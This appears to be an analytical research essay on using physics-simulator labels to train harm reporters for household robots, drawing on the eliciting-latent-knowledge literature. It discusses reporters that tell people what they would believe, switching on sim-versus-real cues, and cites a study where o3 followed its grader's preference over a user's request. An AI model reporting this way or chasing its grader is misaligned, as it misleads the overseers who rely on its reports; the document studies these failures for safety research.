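| Default action | Bottle's health after the default | Harm done by the actual push |
|---|---|---|
| The arm stays still and the bottle falls | 0 | 0 |
| The previous controller pushes harder | 40 | 0 |
| The arm stops the bottle gently | 100 | 30 |

All three answers come from correct physics. The first default suits someone deciding whether to switch the robot on, while the last suits someone who wants to know whether the robot could have done better.

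Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) argue in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* that a default action is the wrong standard for judging harm. Under Richens and colleagues' definition, an agent that takes the default action can never cause harm. Suppose a doctor prescribes a drug according to clinical guidelines and the patient has a rare, severe allergic reaction to it. If following the guidelines is the default, then by this definition the doctor did no harm, which seems wrong.

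Beckers and colleagues use a default level of well-being instead. An action harms someone if the person ends up below that level and the action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome instead of a better one. Whether a diner who leaves no tip harms the waiter then depends on whether waiters in that country can expect tips. They regard this flexibility as a strength because it shows what the two sides of a dispute disagree about.

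They also deal with a case where a simple rerun gives the wrong answer. Suppose the box crushes the bottle, and a tenth of a second later a tin falls from above and would have smashed it anyway. A rerun without the push also ends with a broken bottle, so the difference is zero and the push appears harmless. Their definition of cause allows some facts to stay as they were while the action changes. The tin never actually broke the bottle, because the box already had, so the engineer can hold the tin back in the rerun, find the bottle intact, and conclude that the push broke it.

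The main example in Beckers and colleagues' paper is a self-driving car that finds a stationary car in its lane. It will crash in 8 seconds, but its designers assumed that the driver, Bob, needs 10 seconds to take over. The car steers into the safety fence and injures him slightly. Carrying on would have injured him much more. With that as the only alternative, Beckers and colleagues conclude that the car harmed Bob but did not "strictly" harm him. Bob replies that, with a warning, he would have swerved around the obstacle unhurt. If he is right and a warning counts as an option, the car strictly harmed him. The disagreement is about which alternatives to include, and it can't be resolved by running a simulator.

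Richens and colleagues object that this definition is intractable except in simple models and sometimes classifies harmless actions as harmful. Beckers and colleagues accept that the problem is hard in general, but expect practical cases to involve only a few variables. That seems optimistic for a physics simulator with thousands of continuous variables. Rerunning the simulation with a default action is a more practical way to label millions of runs. The more careful definition could be kept for disputed cases where someone has already identified the few objects that matter.

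nuPlan's fault rule can be seen as a shortcut for a counterfactual test. According to its documentation, the rule is meant to count only collisions that a properly working planner should have prevented, so the default for comparison is good driving. The categories in the table approximate that test without rerunning the simulation.

OOPSIEVERSE more simply compares an object's current health with its health a moment earlier. This is enough for a reporter that only has to warn that something is being damaged, but not for one that has to decide whether the robot is making things worse.

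Richens and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, any objective that depends only on the situation, the action and the outcome can lead a planner to choose a needlessly harmful action if the probabilities of the outcomes change in a certain way. Needlessly harmful means that another action would have served the person at least as well on average, with less harm. Retraining after the change doesn't help, because the fault is in the objective. Both the 20-newton rule and the health score are objectives of this kind. The theorem proves only that such a change exists, not that a household robot is likely to meet one.

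### How good does a crude rule have to be?

The best defence of crude rules is that most damage a robot does involves too much force, so a rough limit on force prevents most of it. Engineers can also inspect a rough limit easily and add terms as they discover omissions. *SLAC* (2025), a method for training real robots, supports this view. It used the same safety reward for all its real-robot tasks, penalising large actions, abrupt changes, collisions and excessive force on the robot. The drop from 15 unsafe trials to 3 on Balaji and colleagues' real arm also supports this view.

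In the shelf task, the safer policy often pushed the cereal box towards a paper bag instead of the glassware. The harm rule could distinguish these pushes only because the bag had a much higher limit than the glass. A rule that counted every collision as harm would have labelled both pushes the same, and the robot would have had no reason to prefer the bag. The limits didn't have to be accurate to distinguish the pushes, since even large errors would have left the glass with the lower limit.

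A reporter that has to detect harm to a particular bottle depends much more on the exact limit. Lowering the limit for total steady force on the wine bottle from 100 newtons to 50 would change the label of the hidden push. Engineers can test the thresholds the same way as the contact settings, by halving and doubling them.

Changing the limit on force won't reveal missing variables, because no limit on force makes water count as damage. To find those variables, the engineer can have a planner optimize for the label, then show people the simulated results of the hundred highest-scoring plans from every angle, including behind the box. If they find a wet laptop in a plan with a perfect health score, the rule is too crude for that planner, even if it worked well on ordinary runs.

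## Do simulator labels prevent a reporter that only says what people would believe?

Training on simulator labels penalizes a reporter that only says what people would believe, provided some training scenes would mislead people. This rules out the simplest form of the failure, but at least two other kinds of reporter can get every label in simulation right and still answer wrongly on a real robot.

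### The vault and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), sets out the problem with an example in which an AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and motors. A world model takes the camera's video and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to people. One such sequence might let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the lens. The world model has to represent the trick somewhere in its latent state to predict that video correctly, but nobody who watches the video can tell that the diamond is gone.

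People could avoid such plans if they could find out from the world model whether the diamond is still there. Christiano and colleagues call the problem of getting a true answer "eliciting latent knowledge". They attach a reporter to the world model and compare two possible kinds. A direct translator works out what the latent state implies about the diamond and reports it in human terms. A human-simulating reporter uses only the predicted video and the actions, and reports what a person who saw them would conclude.

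People can label only the scenes they understand. In those scenes their beliefs are true, so the two reporters give the same answers and have the same training loss. If people get some labels wrong, the human-simulating reporter gets a lower loss because it reproduces their mistakes. On the kitchen shelf, annotators would mislabel every crushed bottle they can't see.

### What labels from hidden state change

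Suppose an engineer simulates 10,000 pushes. In 500 of them the box crushes the hidden bottle, and the joint readings show the extra resistance in a pattern that people overlook. A human-simulating reporter gives each of these 500 pushes a 1 per cent chance of harm. Its cross-entropy loss is $-\ln 0.01 \approx 4.6$ on each one, which adds 0.23 to its average loss over all the pushes. A direct translator that reads the resistance and outputs 0.99 has a loss of only about 0.01 on each. This difference in loss favours the direct translator during training.

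Without the trace in the joint readings, there would be no latent knowledge to elicit, because the best output would be 0.05 for every push and a well-informed person would give the same number.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers differ between two worlds that produce the same video. A bad reporter can earn that reward by using the latent state as a source of random numbers and varying its answers arbitrarily. Simulator labels penalize this strategy because arbitrary answers are often wrong.

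Christiano and colleagues considered three better sources of labels. The one most like a simulator is a trusted person who operates the vault, tries to fool other people, and uses their knowledge of the plan to label the result. These labels penalise a reporter that says what an ordinary onlooker would believe, but not one that says what an ideal onlooker would believe after checking for every trick a person could have thought of. The second reporter would still miss a trick that relied on physics unknown to people.

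The other two sources rely on improving human understanding. AI assistants could help people learn more about the world before they label anything, but training a network may be a more efficient way to gain predictive knowledge than any process people can follow, so the world model could remain better at prediction than they are. Alternatively, people could adopt whatever model of the world best predicts the videos. That model might contain no variable that corresponds to a diamond, in which case people could use it to label little more than the video itself.

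A simulator avoids some of these difficulties. Its label comes from the force on the bottle, so the engineer can simulate random pushes and get labels even for crushes nobody could plan or explain. The variable also has a known meaning, because a programmer defined it. But the simulated scenes contain only the physics people have written into the engine, so they can't train the reporter on effects the engine lacks.

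### Two reporters that survive

The Alignment Research Center also considered training in simulation. It objected that a wide range of realistic simulations would be very hard to build, and that a world model trained only on them would predict reality less well than one trained on real data. If engineers train the world model on both kinds of data, a reporter that translates directly in simulated scenes might not do so in real ones. A learned simulator wouldn't solve this, because its state is a list of uninterpreted numbers, and getting the truth out of them is the original problem.

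A switching reporter answers from the latent state when a scene looks simulated and otherwise says what people would believe. A program-copying reporter fails differently, by giving whatever the label program would output for the scene, including any errors.

We can compare them by asking whether anything is pressing on the bottle with more than 20 newtons, leaving aside whether 20 newtons is the right limit for harm. We assume that the robot's sensors reveal the force and that every label in the training set is correct.

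| Scene | Direct translator | Human-simulating reporter | Program-copying reporter | Switching reporter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated: the box crushes the bottle in full view | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Simulated: the box crushes the bottle out of sight | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Real: the box crushes the bottle out of sight | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Real: the box leans into the space beside the bottle's neck, with a visible gap | No | No | Yes | No |

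In the last row, the program records a false contact because of the convex hull described earlier. Only the human-simulating reporter gets any simulated scene wrong, so adding more scenes of the same kinds would not separate the other three reporters.

The program-copying reporter does little damage if the physics engine is accurate, because its reports are then rarely false. The switching reporter fails in exactly the scenes that the engineer wanted simulator labels for.

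Experiments on language models provide some evidence that training can produce something like the program-copying reporter. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) gave copies of a model opposite beliefs about what its grader preferred, and measured how far their behaviour followed those beliefs. Models trained by reinforcement learning without safety training tended to follow the grader's preferences over those of users or developers. In one example, a version of OpenAI's o3 disregarded a user's request for an odd number when metadata showed that the grader rewarded even ones. A small robot network has no such written information about its grader, so the result is relevant mainly to reporters built from language models.

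The switching reporter needs a cue that distinguishes simulated scenes from real ones, and robot policies trained on both kinds of data retain one. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Sim-and-Real Co-Training in Generative Robot Policies* (2026), a small classifier using a policy's internal features identified the environment almost perfectly in every setting. *Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining of Diffusion Policies for Planar Pushing* (2025) also reports accurate classification, and suggests that a good policy needs to distinguish the two environments because their physics differ. Making the environments look alike lowered the success rate when their physics differed but raised it when their physics matched.

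Engineers could try to remove the cue with an encoder that maps simulated and real images into a shared latent space, as *Generalizable Domain Adaptation for Sim-and-Real Policy Co-Training* (2025) describes. But penalizing the difference between the two made the policies worse in the *Mechanistic Analysis* experiments. A reporter could also get worse, because the same joint readings may mean a different force on the real arm. Even if the cue is present, a reporter might not use it to decide when to tell the truth.

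### The impossibility theorem

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove that perfect feedback during training cannot guarantee an honest agent. They describe the environment as a network of variables linked by cause and effect. The agent gives an answer $D$ to a question about a variable $Y$ that the people asking can't observe. An evaluator makes its own best guess $E$ and rewards the agent if $D = E$.

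They define an honest agent as one that gives the value of $Y$ it considers most probable. If the agent sees a 10 per cent chance of a crushed bottle, the honest answer is "no". A safety filter would need the probability itself, which the theorem doesn't cover. An agent is robustly capable on a set of situations if its answers earn the highest expected reward in all of them.

The theorem rests on these assumptions:

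- The evaluator makes no mistakes in the training situations, but does in at least one other situation.
- The training method is "indifferent" between robustly capable agents, meaning that, for all the developers know, it may produce any agent that does perfectly in training.
- The agent and the developers describe the world with the same variables, and the question has a clear meaning to both.

The last assumption makes the developers' task easier, since it removes the problem of a world model with no variable for a diamond.

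For the proof, let $y^*$ be the most probable value of $Y$ given what the agent observes, and compare two goals:

$$U = 1 \text{ if } D = y^*, \qquad \tilde U = 1 \text{ if } D = E,$$

with each goal worth 0 otherwise. In training $E$ always equals $y^*$, so the same answers maximise both. Now take an agent that pursues $\tilde U$ in every situation, in training and outside it. Its training record is perfect, so an indifferent method may produce it. In the situation where the evaluator is wrong, this agent gives the wrong answer too, even if its own model of the world implies the right one.

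With simulator labels, the evaluator is the label program and the training situations are the simulated scenes. The program would be wrong about the real box that leans beside the bottle's neck, so the theorem covers the reporter that copies the program.

A label program that was right about every possible scene would remove that case, but the switching reporter would remain. Friedl and colleagues derive the theorem from a more general lemma, which covers any second goal that calls for the same answers as the intended goal throughout training and very different answers somewhere else. The switching reporter has such a goal, which is to match the force in scenes that look simulated and match people's beliefs in all other scenes.

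A companion theorem shows that if the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can predict, then under some further technical conditions every robustly capable agent reproduces them. For example, if the training set includes leaning boxes with labels based on the false force, the direct translator loses points and the program-copying reporter doesn't, so better training makes the outcome worse. This is a good reason to drop any scene whose label changes when the engineer varies the contact settings or the collision shapes.

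The main theorem establishes that training isn't guaranteed to produce the right agent, but it gives no probability of failure, and it would be equally true if training produced the wrong agent in one run out of a million. The result depends mainly on the assumption of indifference. In their abstract, Friedl and colleagues rule out certainty for any feedback-based strategy that depends only on behaviour, but their formal theorem applies only to indifferent strategies. Gradient descent, the usual training method, reaches some networks much more readily than others that fit the data equally well, even when the feedback depends only on their answers. If developers learned that it reliably favoured direct translators, the assumption of indifference would no longer hold.

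### Which reporter does training prefer?

One reason for optimism is that a direct translator may be simpler than a human-simulating reporter. It only has to find the bottle and the force in the latent state, while a human-simulating reporter needs a whole model of how people draw conclusions from what they see. Christiano and colleagues considered strengthening the preference for simpler reporters with a penalty on complexity. Their counterexample is a very large world model. Translation becomes more complicated as the world model grows, while the model of a person stays the same size, so copying people eventually becomes simpler. For instance, translating from a world model that tracked atoms would require a long recipe for "bottle".

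ARC found a penalty on computing time somewhat more promising, since a direct translator can reuse work the world model has already done. The penalty fails if the training scenes are easy enough for the reporter to imitate human reasoning with little computation. Both counterexamples describe possible failures, which are enough for ARC to reject a method because it requires methods to work in the worst case, but a robot engineer may reasonably accept one that works for the world models that exist.

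The simplicity argument is stronger against the switching reporter. That reporter already contains a direct translator for simulated scenes, and adds a test for whether a scene looks simulated and a model of what people would believe. If the same translation also works on real scenes, the extra parts make the reporter more complex without improving its performance in training. ARC's contest report describes how this argument could fail if a world model represents things in several distinct ways. If real scenes have their own representation, direct translation needs a second translator, and copying people might be simpler than adding one. The near-perfect classifiers show that the internal features differ between simulation and reality, but the argument depends on whether the force on a bottle is encoded differently, which the classifiers don't establish.

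Small physical reporters have the further advantage that they probably have no model of a human to fall back on. A network that takes a few dozen joint statistics, like one of Bedi's, has not learned from text or human judgements. It can still make the same mistakes as a person. If noise on the real arm hides the resistance, a reporter that also receives images may come to depend on them, and a tidy shelf will then lead it to answer "no", as it would a person. Reporters built from vision-language models, such as I-FailSense and *Guardian*, are more worrying because their training includes a great deal of text about what people see and think.

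Engineers can also create a switching reporter by accident if they train on simulator labels and then on hand-labelled real images. A switching reporter fits both sets perfectly, while the direct translator scores worse wherever the annotators missed a hidden crush. In the companion theorem's terms, the annotators are an evaluator that makes predictable mistakes.

### Evidence from language models

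Researchers have tested similar questions on language models, where they can control what the model knows and what it outputs. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when "Bob" did. They then trained simple linear reporters on the models' internal activations, using only easy questions with "Alice" in the prompt, and tested them on hard questions with "Bob". "Bob" corresponds to a real-looking scene because it is the cue that makes the model's output wrong.

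The best method recovered 75 per cent of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance. Its area under the curve was 0.79, compared with 0.53 for a reporter that had learned Bob's errors and 0.87 for one that had learned the truth from Alice's answers. Reporters attached to the middle layers usually still tracked the truth, but those on later layers sometimes followed the model's false output. This suggests that a harm reporter should read the latent state well before the layers that produce the final prediction. The experiment may have been an easy case, though, because Mallen and colleagues added the errors by lightly retraining models that could already answer many of the questions.

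In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested methods that learn from easy labels or from none, and got worse results on examples where some feature was more prominent than truth. When the prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct, nearly every method's answers matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. When a maths prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of the solutions, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. On a mixture of maths and political claims, some methods separated the examples by the dataset they came from, the kind of cue a switching reporter would use.

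Simulator labels are better than anything these methods had, because they include the hard, hidden cases. But those cases are all simulated, so using the reporter on real scenes still relies on generalisation. Canavan and colleagues warn that failures of this kind can go unnoticed, because nobody has the true labels that would expose them.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, August 2026) proposes a method intended to control the generalisation directly. The method adds a description of the evaluator to every training example, then, at deployment, describes a better evaluator than any in training. An engineer could tag some labels "person watching the camera" and others "simulated force", then ask the deployed reporter for the answer that a force sensor inside the bottle would give.

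In one experiment, a language model checked single-digit sums. The reward for approving a wrong answer depended on a stated "suggestibility level", which was never below 33 per cent in training. At a stated level of 0 per cent, the model approved 21.6 per cent of wrong answers, compared with 47.9 per cent for a model trained without the descriptions. The 21.6 per cent is an average over nine training runs, and in three of them the model kept its habit of agreeing. In the other experiment, the models learned from politically slanted articles. The descriptions raised even-handedness from 49.8 to 64.8 per cent. The original model had scored 82.0 per cent before it learned from any slanted articles, so the method undid less than half of the damage.

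These results show that a description can help a model generalise somewhat beyond the evaluators it trained with. They provide little evidence about hidden facts, since anyone can check a single-digit sum. ARC's contest report had already described how a closely related idea could fail. A model may learn how labels vary with the quality of the evaluator, and then behave badly when asked about a quality the labelling process could never have produced. Harris and colleagues accept that a model might discount an implausible description, but they expect the description to have some influence. The shelf is a favourable case because an engineer can really put a force sensor in a bottle. The training set could include a few dozen real pushes with such a sensor under that tag, so that the description would no longer be hypothetical.

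### An experiment on the shelf

An engineer could also use the dummy bottle with a force sensor inside, proposed earlier for measuring accuracy, to find out which of the four reporters they have. The engineer trains a world model on simulated and real pushes and the reporter on simulator labels alone. The test set contains 50 pushes for each row of the table. A group of people see the same images and joint readings as the robot and record what they believe.

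Before testing a reporter on the hidden crushes, the engineer trains a reference reporter on the dummy's readings from a separate set of real pushes to check that the crushes can be detected. If the reference can't detect them either, the robot's sensors or the world model's encoder may have lost the information about the force, and the scenes can't show whether the tested reporter is a direct translator. If the reference catches 45 of the 50 real crushes and the tested reporter catches 20, the information was available and the tested reporter didn't use it.

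A shortfall like that could come from a switching reporter or from one that handles noise badly, and two further tests would help tell them apart. In the first, the engineer takes the simulated hidden crushes and makes the images look real, leaving the joint readings and forces unchanged. A switching reporter changes its answers from "yes" to "no". A reporter that only handles the real arm's noise badly should keep most of its "yes" answers, because that noise is absent from this test.

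The second test changes what people believe but not the force. The engineer pours red water around an untouched dummy, so people think the bottle has broken under the box, but the sensor reads zero. If the simulator never rendered a spill, there is no particular reason to expect a reporter without a model of people to answer "yes", but a switching reporter should answer "yes", as people would.

The leaning box identifies the program-copying reporter if no leaning boxes appeared in training. If the reporter is built from a language model, the engineer can also use the method of opposite beliefs. The engineer trains one copy on documents stating that the label program counts the gap beside the neck as contact, and another on documents stating that it doesn't. A program-copying reporter would answer differently in the two copies, while a direct translator would answer "no" in both.
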